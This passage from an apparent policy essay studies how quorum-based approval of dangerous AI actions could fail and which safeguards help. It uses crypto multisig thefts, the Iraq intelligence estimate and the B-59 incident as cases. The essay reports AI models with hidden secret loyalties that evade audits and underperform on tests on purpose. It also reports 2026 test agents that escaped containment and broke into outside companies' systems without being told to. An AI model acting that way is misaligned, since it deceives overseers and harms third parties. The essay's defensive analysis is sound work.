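The risk depends heavily on whether auditors could detect a secret loyalty. Forethought accepts that detection methods will improve too, but warns that auditors may have weaker AI than the developer, or too little access to its models and training data. A secretly loyal model might also deliberately do badly on tests to hide its capabilities.

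In experiments reported in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), small models with a narrow secret loyalty mostly passed audits by outsiders who could not see inside the models, while an AI monitor with access to the training data flagged some of the tampered examples. This shows that a secret loyalty can survive some kinds of audit, but not that anyone has planted one in a system that institutions use.

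The wider argument remains a forecast. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote in April 2025 that the danger required AI far more capable than the systems of the time, able to surpass leading experts in fields such as persuasion and hacking. They also thought it would have been very difficult at that point to give a prominent AI system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing. AI has advanced a great deal since, and it has already surpassed some experts in persuasion, at least in text conversations.

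### Talking officials round

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, then rated it again. A control group discussed a non-political topic. Most of the human persuaders could win prizes of up to £1,000. The elite debaters among them included four world champions.

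| Human persuaders | Average shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still did better than the coached debaters until the researchers held it to human speed and length. It normally replied almost instantly, with 294 words on average, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words.

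The AI's advantage seems to have come from the number of factual claims it could fit into a conversation. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart. Officials might have the same difficulty with a long technical submission, particularly if they had to decide quickly.

However, approving a request is an act, and changing someone's opinion doesn't always change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on behaviour. In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Conversations with AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

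Five to ten months after the conversations, the shift in attitudes produced by AI had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This would be a serious limitation for someone trying to win a distant election, but less of one for an adversary who needs an official to stay persuaded only long enough to sign.

Requiring several officials to agree can magnify AI's advantage over human persuaders. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans. If seven officials were just as easy to persuade and each responded independently, AI would win over at least five of them about 20% of the time, and human persuaders only 1–5% of the time. These percentages are not estimates of the risk, because real officials should be much harder to persuade that a catastrophic action is safe.

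Persuasion also seems much weaker when people haven't agreed to have an argument. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the open conversation moved it by 21. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots cannot force people into open arguments.

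Others have reached similar conclusions. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that being persuasive is the easy part, getting people's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that the large effects seen in studies have appeared in the real world.

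A quorum's officials might be more exposed to AI persuasion than the general public, because their job requires them to read the case for approval. An applicant could use AI to write that case and answer every objection. But the officials would also have colleagues, expert advisers and time to check claims, which the participants in these experiments mostly lacked. Neither Hackenburg and colleagues nor Velez and colleagues tested officials deciding on catastrophic risks, so nobody knows which difference matters more.

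A single persuasive system may also work better on some quorum members than on others. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Finds Gemini Can Shift People's Beliefs and Spending* describes an experiment with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. The AI was most effective on financial decisions and least effective on health, and the results in India differed markedly from the other two countries' results. An international quorum might therefore resist persuasion better than seven agencies from one country.

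### Intruders in several systems

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests of hacking ability, although nobody had told the models to attack real targets.

OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were looking for the answers to the test, according to *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company's servers* (Gold, 2026). *OpenAI finds evidence other AI agents escaped containment* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the intrusion also compromised accounts at four other companies. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its test sessions and found that its models had accessed three organisations' systems. A mistake had left those models connected to the internet.

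The intrusions often went unnoticed at first. Hugging Face detected the attack itself and reported it to law enforcement before learning where it came from. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the models were active in Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July, but that OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July. *Claude AI hacked three companies during tests, highlighting growing security risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the Anthropic incidents dated back as far as April, but that two of the three organisations did not know about them until Anthropic contacted them in late July.

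These incidents show that AI agents can enter several real organisations' systems without human direction, and that the victims and the developer may not notice. Slow detection would be especially harmful for a quorum because it would give an intruder time to compromise more members before the first one replaces its keys.

These incidents do not show that AI could steal five signing keys. The developers had reduced or removed the models' safeguards for the tests, and nothing suggests that the victims were as well protected as a national security agency should be. An institution could also keep its signing key on a device that never connects to a network. The models had reached real targets by accident while trying to complete exercises, whereas an attack on a quorum would have to succeed against particular institutions.

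An adversary could nevertheless use copies of an AI agent to try to compromise all seven members at once, with the copies sharing what they learned. A human team would have to choose where to spend its time. If several members used the same software, one flaw might expose each of those members.

An intruder might not need the keys either. If it altered the test results that officials read, they could approve a dangerous request in good faith with their own keys. Blocking the quorum would be easier still, because disabling the systems of any three members would prevent every approval.

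### AI on the members' side

AI could also make members harder to deceive. A small agency might not have enough engineers to examine a large training run, but AI could help it read the developer's records, repeat important tests and look for contradictions. Members would then depend less on the developer's account. In a limited example, the monitor in Lamerton and Roger's experiment found signs of tampering that outside questioning had mostly missed.

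Using different models would still help, even though their errors overlap. In Kim and colleagues' data, two models that were both wrong gave different answers 40% of the time on one leaderboard and 58% on the other. Such disagreement shows officials that at least one model is wrong. If the models could only answer "safe" or "dangerous", two wrong models would give the same answer, and officials would see no disagreement. Members would therefore learn more by asking for specific findings, such as how much computation a training run used or which safety tests the model under review failed.

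Goel and colleagues also found that variety was useful when weaker models helped train stronger ones. Across 12 pairs, the stronger model improved more on tasks where the two models differed more. A checker less capable than the developer's AI might similarly help a member if it knew different things.

But the same falsified report would mislead seven different models. Each member would need access to original evidence, including training data where secret loyalties were a concern, and a way to confirm that the developer had not altered it. The members' AI would also have to be capable enough to understand that evidence. Forethought recommends giving several independent parties access to advanced AI, so that a small group cannot keep the best systems for itself. It also recommends that governments buy critical systems from more than one supplier.

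Officials would still need the skill to question what their AI told them, and some experts should examine the evidence before seeing its answer. Human reviewers may add variety that another model would not. Kim and colleagues cite research which found that language models' responses to creative tasks were much more alike than people's, although nobody seems to have tested whether this holds for safety assessments.

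Finding enough independent suppliers could be harder. Forethought noted in April 2025 that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever held the top score on one demanding science benchmark. If the most capable models still came from so few companies, some members of a seven-member quorum would have to share suppliers or use weaker models. When one of those companies asked for approval, some members might check the request with that company's own AI, and others with AI from a competitor that would benefit from a refusal.

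## What happened when real quorums were tested?

There is no AI quorum to study, so the nearest tests come from other fields. Cryptocurrency has the most similar mechanism. People who hold large sums of it often require k of n digital keys to approve a transfer, which a computer network then carries out. Government cases involve judgement closer to what an AI quorum would need, although governments' rules for reaching agreement are looser.

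In each case, the important measure is the gap between the number of approvals the rules required and the number of separate failures needed to obtain them. A wallet that needs five signatures has a nominal threshold of five, but its effective threshold is one if an attacker can get all five by breaking into one company.

### Ronin's forgotten permission

Ronin is a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly. The company Sky Mavis built it for the online game Axie Infinity. In March 2022 a "bridge" let players move money between Ronin and Ethereum, a much larger blockchain. Each withdrawal needed approval from five of nine validators, computers that each held a signing key.

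On 23 March attackers obtained five signatures and took 173,600 ether, Ethereum's currency, and 25.5 million digital dollars. *Hackers just stole more than a half billion dollars* (Locke, 2022) put the loss at about $622 million.

Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators. The fifth signature came from Axie DAO, a separate organisation connected with the game. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that Axie DAO had agreed to let Sky Mavis sign some transactions on the DAO's behalf in November 2021, when Sky Mavis was struggling with a surge of users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. Three months later, anyone who got inside Sky Mavis's systems could still collect all five signatures there.

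The attackers got in through one employee. Ronin's *Back to Building* describes constant attacks on staff through fraudulent messages, one of which eventually worked. The bridge had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals, so Sky Mavis did not discover the theft until 29 March, six days later, when a user complained that they could not withdraw 5,000 ether.

Ronin's developers soon named the small number of validators as the root cause, and planned to increase it to 21 and eventually to more than 100. A rough calculation suggests that the main problem was one company's control of several validators. If nine independent validators each had a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance of losing at least five would be about 33 in a million. Putting four of them under one company raises it to about 1.1%, because an attacker then needs only that company and any one of the other five. The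 leftover permission raises it to 5%, because the attacker then needs only the company. Concentrating the keys multiplied the risk by more than the permission did, so extra validators would help only if other organisations ran them.

Sky Mavis also raised the threshold from five to eight right after it discovered the theft. On the same assumptions, and with the permission still in place, this would have cut the risk from 5% to about 24 in a million, because an attacker with five signatures would still have needed three of the four remaining validators. The higher threshold would have helped because the shared weakness reached only five validators.

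Raising the threshold to eight also meant that two slow validators, or Sky Mavis on its own, could stop every withdrawal. Sky Mavis had originally chosen a threshold of five because some validators kept falling behind the rest of the network.

### What Bybit's signers saw

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, kept much of its ether in a "cold" wallet, whose keys stay offline. On 21 February 2025 its staff approved what looked like a routine transfer to another of the company's wallets. The cold wallet needed signatures from three of six people, according to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025), and three honest signers provided valid ones.

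They had actually approved a change to the software that controlled the wallet. The new software gave control to the attackers, who took about $1.46 billion. The FBI (2025) blamed North Korea and put the theft at about $1.5 billion.

The signers had viewed and approved transactions on a website run by an outside supplier, Safe. Attackers had altered the website to display the expected transfer while sending a different request for signature. The alteration affected only Bybit, so Safe's other customers had no reason to notice anything.

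Bybit (2025) announced that two forensic firms, Sygnia and Verichains, had found no sign that Bybit's systems had been compromised. Bybit had an interest in that conclusion, but Safe accepted it too, which makes it more credible. DL News quotes Sygnia's finding that the malicious code came from Safe's infrastructure. CryptoSlate's *Safe’s internal investigation reveals developer’s laptop breach led to Bybit hack* reports that Safe traced the breach to one developer's laptop. Three signatures had therefore depended on the security of one computer, whose owner was neither a signer nor a Bybit employee.

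The signers had one more chance to notice, because each used a signing device with its own screen. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last and later said he had not checked the details on his device, according to the security firm CertiK. But a more careful signer might also have missed the problem. Curvegrid notes that basic models of the device could not show such a transaction in readable form, and CertiK found that the attackers had disguised the change as an ordinary transfer.

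Raising the threshold would have helped much less than it did at Ronin, because all six signers would have been reading the same false page. Even if one signer had noticed the deception, three of the other five could still have approved unless that signer warned them.

CertiK compares the attack to the theft of about $50 million from Radiant Capital, another cryptocurrency business, four months earlier. The screens of Radiant's signers showed legitimate transactions while their devices received malicious ones, and neither manual review nor a simulation of the transaction revealed the difference. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) calls it a known failure pattern for signers to approve what a screen displays instead of what the device signs.

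*The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026) points out that Bybit's wallet software had passed an outside audit, but nobody had audited the interface people used to approve transactions. *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3* (2026) faults Bybit for having too few independent checks on what a transaction would do and no live monitoring for unusual approvals.

Bybit noticed the theft quickly, and Zhou was explaining it in a live broadcast about two hours later. But the theft began with an attack on Safe's developer earlier that month, according to Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, which says the intruders avoided notice by working during the developer's normal hours.

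An AI quorum could easily reproduce this weakness. In Aarne and Petrie's chip design, members approve a new ruleset by signing a software update. Few officials could read the update themselves, so most would rely on a tool or summary to learn what it did. If every member used the same one, whoever controlled it could present the repeal of a safety rule as routine maintenance.

### Drift's approvals in advance

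Drift is a trading platform on another blockchain, Solana. Any two members of its five-person "Security Council" could change its most important settings with immediate effect. On 1 April 2026 attackers used two members' approvals to make themselves the platform's administrator. They then removed its withdrawal limits, made it accept a nearly worthless token as security for loans, and borrowed real assets against the token. BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) counts 31 withdrawals in about 12 minutes.

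The attackers had obtained the two council members' signatures without stealing their keys. They had spent months earning the trust of Drift's staff, according to *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring. From autumn 2025, people posing as a trading firm met the staff at conferences, joined working sessions, helped to fix small problems and deposited more than $1 million of their own money. The two members eventually signed requests without realising that they were handing over control.

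They did so days before the theft. A signed transaction on Solana normally expires within a couple of minutes, but an optional feature can keep it valid indefinitely. BlockSec infers from public records that the attackers had two approvals by 23 March. On 27 March Drift replaced a council member, a planned change that happened to cancel both approvals. By 30 March the attackers seem to have obtained two more.

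Changing a quorum's membership is one way to remove compromised members, but here it delayed the attackers by only three days. BlockSec suggests the change may have helped them, because people expect unusual signature requests during a handover.

Approvals that never expire also make a quorum easier to assemble. The attackers could deceive one person into signing, wait until they had deceived the other, and choose when to use both signatures. A member who had second thoughts could not simply withdraw. If an AI quorum's approvals stayed valid indefinitely, an adversary would have years to obtain the fifth signature.

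No delay period gave anyone a chance to intervene once the attackers acted. Four Pillars, a research firm, reports that Drift publicly warned its users about two hours after the attack began, long after the withdrawals had finished. The software worked as designed. Three firms had audited it between 2022 and 2024, but the audits had not covered how council members handled their approvals.

Published figures for the loss differ:

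- about $280 million, from Drift itself, in Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026)
- $285.3 million, from BlockSec's count of the attackers' withdrawals
- $295.7 million, from the loss database ORX News, in *Op risk data*

The gap may reflect different prices for the many kinds of token that the attackers took. The sources disagree much more about what share of Drift's assets was lost. ORX News puts it at about half, whereas Four Pillars reports that Drift held about $309 million just before the attack, which would make it more than 90%. The two sources may be measuring different things.

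It is unclear whether one request deceived both members or each had to be deceived separately. Two people had to make a mistake, so the effective threshold was arguably still two. But the same visitors had spent months courting the small team, so requiring a third signature would have meant deceiving one more person in a group that already trusted them.

### Iraq's weapons and one informant

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. It stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, and it described mobile factories for making them. Investigators found neither after the invasion of March 2003. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb concluded in its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about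 Iraq's weapons.

The agencies' senior officials met to approve the text, but they did not follow a k-of-n rule. An agency that disagreed could add a dissent but could not prevent publication. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on nuclear weapons. Specialists at the Energy Department doubted that aluminium tubes bought by Iraq were meant for enriching uranium, though their department still agreed that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme. No agency dissented about the mobile factories.

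That claim rested almost entirely on one Iraqi defector in Germany, codenamed Curveball. German intelligence officers questioned him and passed on what he told them, and the US Defense Intelligence Agency circulated almost 100 reports based on it without establishing whether he was credible. The US Senate intelligence committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) found that only one American official had met him before the war, and that this official came away with doubts.

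The estimate appeared to have support from three other human sources, but the Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled one of them a fabricator in May 2002. The agency had failed to withdraw his earlier reporting, so the analysts who wrote the estimate used it anyway. Some CIA officers also heard doubts about Curveball before the invasion that should have changed the whole group's judgement, but the commission found that those doubts never reached the policymakers who were relying on him.

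Britain's agreement added little, because British intelligence had also used Curveball's reports. The Butler committee's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) judged those reports seriously flawed. A quorum that included both countries would have counted two approvals based on the same man's story.

Both American inquiries found no evidence that political pressure had made analysts change their conclusions, although the commission thought the atmosphere had discouraged scepticism. The agencies relied on the same misleading evidence, like the jurors in Dietrich and List's model, and if the inquiries were right, nobody had bribed or coerced them.

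The CIA formally withdrew Curveball's reporting in May 2004, about 19 months after the estimate and more than a year after the invasion. The harm caused by the error is hard to assess because historians still disagree about how much the estimate influenced the decision to go to war. The agencies failed as joint advisers rather than as a binding quorum, since nobody needed their permission to invade. Their task was still the closest of these cases to what an AI quorum would do, because they had to judge a hidden danger from incomplete evidence that they could not easily check.

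### The refusal on B-59

A famous story from the Cuban missile crisis suggests the opposite. On 27 October 1962, American warships tracking a Soviet submarine, B-59, dropped small explosive charges to make it surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had lost contact with Moscow and were suffering from heat and foul air, and some thought that war might already have begun.

In the usual version of the story, three officers had to agree before the submarine could fire the torpedo. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, wanted to fire. Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine's brigade, refused, and so prevented a nuclear war.

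The evidence does not fully support the story. It comes mainly from Vadim Orlov, who led a radio-interception team on board and whose account became widely known only in 2002. Orlov recalled that Savitsky lost his temper and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, then calmed down and decided to surface after consulting Arkhipov and Maslennikov. Arkhipov may well have been decisive in that conversation, but Orlov described neither a formal vote nor a lone veto.

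Other recollections differ. In his own 1997 account, Arkhipov said the danger came after the submarine had surfaced, when low-flying American aircraft blinded the officers with searchlights and fired near them. In *New Sources on the Role of Soviet Submarines in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2005), the historian Svetlana Savranskaya gathered testimony from surviving submarine commanders, who disagreed about whether their orders allowed them to use a nuclear torpedo without Moscow's permission. Some fellow submariners doubted Orlov's account.

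Even if the usual story is true, Arkhipov's refusal prevented the launch only because the rule required all three men to agree. Under a two-of-three rule, Savitsky and Maslennikov could have fired without him.

The story also depends on luck. Arkhipov held a post in the brigade, not in B-59's regular crew, and could have sailed on one of the brigade's other submarines. The three officers heard the same explosions in the same heat, with no news from outside. The United States had sent Moscow a description of its signalling charges, but the message apparently never reached the submarine. If Arkhipov did judge the situation differently, he did so with the same information as the other two. He had survived a reactor accident on another submarine the year before, which some writers think had taught him to stay calm.

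### Nominal and effective independence

| Case | Approval rule | What it took in practice | What failed | Time to discovery | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, 2022 | 5 of 9 keys | Access to one company's systems | Concentrated keys and an old permission | 6 days | About $622 million |
| Bybit, 2025 | 3 of 6 signers | Control of one supplier's website | Signers saw a false description | About 2 hours or less | About $1.46 billion |
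| Drift, 2026 | 2 of 5 signers | One campaign that deceived two people | Misunderstood approvals, no expiry and no delay | About 2 hours or less | $280–296 million |
| Iraq estimate, 2002 | Joint text, with dissents allowed | Mainly one informant, for the mobile factories | Agencies shared an unchecked source | About 19 months | No agreed figure |
| B-59, 1962 | Three of three, in the disputed version | Unknown | Nothing, if the refusal happened as told | Not applicable | None |

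The times to discovery for Bybit and Drift are counted from the theft, and would be far longer if counted from the first compromise. Some of the preparations were visible to anyone on public blockchains. Bybit's attackers published their malicious software three days before using it, and Drift's attackers set up the accounts for their advance approvals nine days ahead. It seems that nobody whose job was to stop the thefts was looking for these records.

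At both Bybit and Drift, the decisive signatures changed who was in control but did not move any money. After that, the attackers needed no further approval from the signers. Repealing an AI ruleset would work the same way.

The *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* treats all three thefts as North Korean operations, with combined losses of more than $2.4 billion, so they are not independent evidence about how quorums fail. They show how one patient, well-funded state steals money, and that state evidently finds deception and intrusion effective. They provide little evidence about bribery or gradual capture, and none about the kind of coercion that preceded Germany's Enabling Act.

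Attacks on people appear to be common, but wider data don't show how often they defeat a quorum. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* attributes between 66% and 75% of annual cryptocurrency losses in 2023, 2024 and 2025 to attacks on people and their credentials rather than on code. It treats 2022 as an exception and classes the Ronin attack as a failure of software or signatures. Ronin's own account attributes the attack to a deceived employee, so the change between 2022 and later years may partly reflect how the study classified its cases.

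### From keys to institutions

A signing key is much simpler than an institution. Bybit's signers could approve a transfer within minutes, whereas a national safety agency would have technical staff, lawyers, written procedures and probably weeks to decide. Rival governments would also distrust each other, a protection that colleagues in one company lack. Chinese officials, for example, would be unlikely to read a ruleset only through software supplied by the United States.

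Other differences make an AI quorum's task harder. Bybit's signers had to check what a transaction would do, which was a definite fact. Members judging a training run would have to predict how a new system might behave, and even a perfectly accurate display of the request would not settle that. An institution's size is also not a good reason to trust its judgement, since the agencies behind the Iraq estimate had thousands of trained staff and still depended on one informant.

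Theft also gets noticed eventually because the money is gone, whereas a dangerous AI system approved on false evidence might show no obvious sign of trouble for months. Money, unlike a model's published weights, can sometimes be replaced or recovered. Sky Mavis, for example, promised to reimburse Ronin's users.

We can't tell from these cases how often quorums fail. Reporters cover a billion-dollar theft, but they rarely hear about a signer who declined a strange request, and nobody has counted the wallets that were working correctly when Bybit's failed. Even a famous refusal like the one on B-59 can be hard to establish, because it left no wreckage to investigate and its history depends on what a few survivors remembered decades later.

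In October 2026, Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $6.3 billion in the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, according to The National's *How a $6 billion hack became the world's biggest crypto theft* (2026). Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) reports that the attackers took over employees' computers and reached the company's internal signing service, so this was not clearly a quorum failure.

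Binance also said it had stopped 57 other North Korean attempts during 2026 (Greig, 2026, *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*). If the October theft was the only success, its defences stopped about 98% of these attempts. Binance could survive the theft because it had the money to promise full repayment, and its partners froze about $3 billion of the stolen funds within a day.

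## Which design features limit this failure, and what do they cost?

Companies can sometimes recover or replace stolen money, but nobody can recall a model's weights after their release, so an AI quorum would depend much more on safeguards that act beforehand. Some make a corrupt approval harder to obtain, while others limit what it can do or leave time to stop it. Many also give somebody a new way to obstruct decisions. Most working examples come from cryptocurrency, because nobody has built AI chips that a quorum controls.

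### Signatures from every bloc

In the seven-member example, bloc A has three members, bloc B has two, and C and D are independent. A bloc rule could require five signatures in total, including at least one from A, one from B and one from either C or D, much like Simmons's hypothetical treaty between two national teams.

Suppose A, B, C and D each have a 2% chance of being wholly compromised, independently of each other. Under the plain five-of-seven rule, an adversary needs bloc A together with either bloc B or both C and D. (B, C and D have only four votes between them.) The chance of a compromised quorum is

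0.02 × (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.02²) ≈ 0.00041,

or about 0.041%. Under the bloc rule, the adversary needs A, B and at least one of C and D, so the chance is

0.02 × 0.02 × (1 − 0.98²) ≈ 0.000016,

or about 0.0016%, some 26 times less.

The drawback is two new vetoes. Bloc A could already block every action, but now B can too, and so can C and D if both refuse. On the same assumptions, the chance that compromised members can block every action rises from about 2.1% to 4.0%.

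The bloc rule helps this much only if members of the same bloc tend to be compromised together. If each of the seven is compromised separately with probability 5%, the rule lowers the risk only from about 6.0 to 5.5 in a million, because 19 of the 21 possible groups of five already satisfy it. The rule also doesn't protect against a weakness shared across blocs, such as a flaw in a signing device that everyone uses. Because it requires only one signature from B, a single bribed official there could supply it over the other member's objections.

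Some cryptocurrency networks already follow a related standard. L2BEAT rates the security of rollups, which are networks that process transactions separately and record the results on Ethereum. To get more than the lowest rating under L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework*, a rollup needs a security council with at least eight members and a 75% threshold. L2BEAT counts all the keys held by one organisation as one, then works out the fewest organisations that could reach the threshold together. By that measure, Ronin's five-of-nine scheme needed only two organisations, or one while the forgotten permission lasted. If each bloc counts as one organisation, the plain five-of-seven rule needs two and the bloc rule needs three.

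The same standard also requires that members outside the main operator be able to block an upgrade, according to Base, a rollup run by the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The operator therefore cannot push a change through if those members all oppose it. Rival states would be harder to classify than companies. A state that had secretly sided with bloc A would still count as independent, and members might argue for years about which bloc each state belonged to.

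### Separate evidence

A bloc rule is little help if every bloc reads the same falsified report. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, proposes that an AI agent should have to collect evidence from several independent authorities before it can do anything seriously risky. It works like this:

1. The agent declares the action it wants to take. A central hub gives the request a random identifier and lists the evidence required.
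2. A separate authority checks each fact. To prescribe a controlled drug, for example, the agent would need confirmation from the patient's records, a drug-interaction service and a licensing register.
3. Each authority signs its finding together with the identifier and an expiry time, so that nobody can reuse it for another request.
4. The hub checks the signatures and applies fixed rules to the findings. It refuses unless the rules permit the action.

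Salfeld-Nebgen has published proof-of-concept software. A quorum could use the same arrangement, with one laboratory testing a model for dangerous abilities, another inspecting the data centre and a third examining the training data. The members would still vote, but no single organisation would have written the whole file.

Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the hub can confirm who signed a finding but not whether it is true. If each fact has only one source, each source can deceive all seven members about its own part. If each of three laboratories has a 5% chance of misleading them, the chance that at least one does so is about 14%. If two laboratories check each fact and their errors are independent, the chance that both mislead the members about the same fact is below 1%. But this doubles the work and exposes the developer's secrets to more outsiders.

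Hardware might reduce the secrecy problem. Petrie and colleagues describe tests that run inside protected chips, which hide the model's weights from the tester and the test questions from the developer. Researchers have prototyped this with existing technology. Hiding the questions also makes it harder for a developer to train a model to underperform on them.

Members would also need separate advisers, both human and AI, because people who share an adviser can all misread good evidence in the same way. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026), a design for approving changes in AI systems, can require a more varied group of evaluators to approve riskier changes. Even so, a harmful plan could pass if someone split it into steps that each looked legitimate, as Salfeld-Nebgen also concedes.

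### Who signed, and what they signed

Signatures need to be counted carefully. Schrock bars the person who requested an action from approving it, and rejects any quorum in which two approvers use the same key, even under different names. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion to the report by Petrie and colleagues, shows why the second check matters. Its sample code for approving chip updates counts each name only once but doesn't compare keys, so one key listed under two names would count twice. The code is only a sketch, and a real version could easily add the check.

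Neither design can detect that one person has registered two keys under two names. Schrock leaves that check to whoever enrols the approvers. The institutional equivalent would be two agencies that answer to the same minister, a link that no signature check can reveal.

Every signature in Schrock's scheme covers a digest of the exact action and a digest of the approval rules, so nobody can transfer it to a different action or count it under later rules. Each approval also works only once. These checks exist in working software and prevent substitution after signing, but they would not have prevented the Bybit theft, because the signers approved the exact malicious change that the attackers sent them. Schrock says explicitly that binding a signature to an action does not show what the signer understood.

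Members could reduce that gap by decoding each request on their own equipment, with software from different suppliers. They would have to maintain several such tools and update them all whenever the request format changed.

### Expiry and renewal

An approval that expires gives an attacker less time to collect the others. Drift's attackers could prepare their approvals days ahead because a Solana feature kept the approvals valid. *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million* (Garcia, 2026) quotes Drift's statement, which attributed the takeover to that feature. BlockSec recommends approvals that expire or that signers can revoke.

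Schrock's 15-minute limit relies on the times reported with the signatures. A signer could backdate these, so the executor also needs a trusted clock. An expiry date won't stop an adversary who has all five members ready on the same day. It also makes it easy for obstructive members to block approval by asking questions until the deadline passes.

The permission can also expire. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes chips that need a regularly renewed licence, which sets the oldest version of the rules the chip may run. If the licence lasts three months, an owner can ignore a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licences reduce that delay but create more work for owners, and a missed renewal would stop their chips.

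Renewing keys shuts out anyone who stole the old ones. Replacing officers can remove people who have taken bribes, but a captured institution would probably appoint someone similar. Handovers also carry risks, as Drift's did.

If all members replace their officers at once, one corrupted selection process could fill all the posts. Staggered terms slow such a takeover, but they also slow the removal of officers an adversary already controls.

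### Refusals and review time

If the executor only counts approvals, it cannot distinguish a member that refused from one that was away. In Schrock's design, a refusal is a signed decision that nobody can later turn into an approval. Investigators can find it afterwards, and other members can ask the dissenter what it noticed. The applicant could still submit a new request while the dissenter is away, so members need to see earlier refusals of similar requests.

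*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* describes a rule that also counts rejections. A change fails if an evaluator with a veto rejects it, or if total rejections reach a set number. It passes if neither happens and there are enough approvals. Anything else goes to further review. Suppose a seven-member quorum needed five approvals and fewer than two rejections. Five compromised members could not overrule two who actively rejected an action. However, any two members could also block every action, whereas it would take three if only approvals counted.

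A government that can read the voting records can punish a member that refused to approve an action, and a briber who can read them can check that an official voted as agreed. Secret votes would protect the members, but investigators would then struggle to identify who had approved a catastrophic action.

Schrock recommends showing earlier approvers' decisions to later ones in some high-value cases, partly to expose an organiser who gives them different accounts. This makes the members' decisions less independent. A member who sees four approvals may assume the others have checked. One who sees that the threshold has already been met knows its own vote won't change the result, and in Dal Bó's model that makes the member cheaper to bribe. A compromise would be to show every member the text the others received but hide their decisions until all had voted.

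Review times can expose members that sign without reading. The system records when each approver first opened a request and when they approved it. Approving a thousand-page submission after 40 seconds is strong evidence of rubber-stamping, and Schrock allows an organisation to discount approvals that come too quickly. Schrock also suggests watching how often each role refuses. However, whoever collects the signatures usually supplies the times and could falsify them. An official can also leave a document open all afternoon without reading it.

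Adding approvers can even reduce scrutiny. Schrock warns that responsibility may become so diffuse that no approver feels their vote is decisive, and therefore restricts quorums to rare, high-consequence actions. Schrock also forbids implementers from claiming that the scheme is collusion-proof. If collusion or coercion reaches a full quorum, the system needs safeguards that still work after approval.

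### A delay period with a right to cancel

The Ethereum Name Service (ENS), which registers names for use on Ethereum, waits two days before putting proposals approved by its token holders into effect. During that time, any five members of an eight-person security council can cancel a proposal (ENS, 2026). The council cannot propose anything, change what voters approved or move money from the treasury. A written mandate limits it to emergencies such as fraud, bought votes or breaches of the ENS constitution, and excludes ordinary disagreements. Its power expires after two years unless voters extend it.

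Two days is much longer than Bybit or Drift took to discover their thefts, but Ronin took six. This comparison overstates the delay's value, because Bybit and Drift noticed money leaving, and Ronin found out when a user could not withdraw any. During a delay period nothing has left yet, so somebody has to examine the pending action and recognise the danger. If a test report had deceived all seven members, another two days of study might easily fail to reveal the problem.

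L2BEAT's standard uses longer waits. Upgrades from outside the security council must wait at least seven days, and the highest rating requires 30 days for unwanted upgrades, so that users can withdraw their money first. Nobody can withdraw from the effects of a dangerous AI release, so a delay is useful there only if someone can cancel the release.

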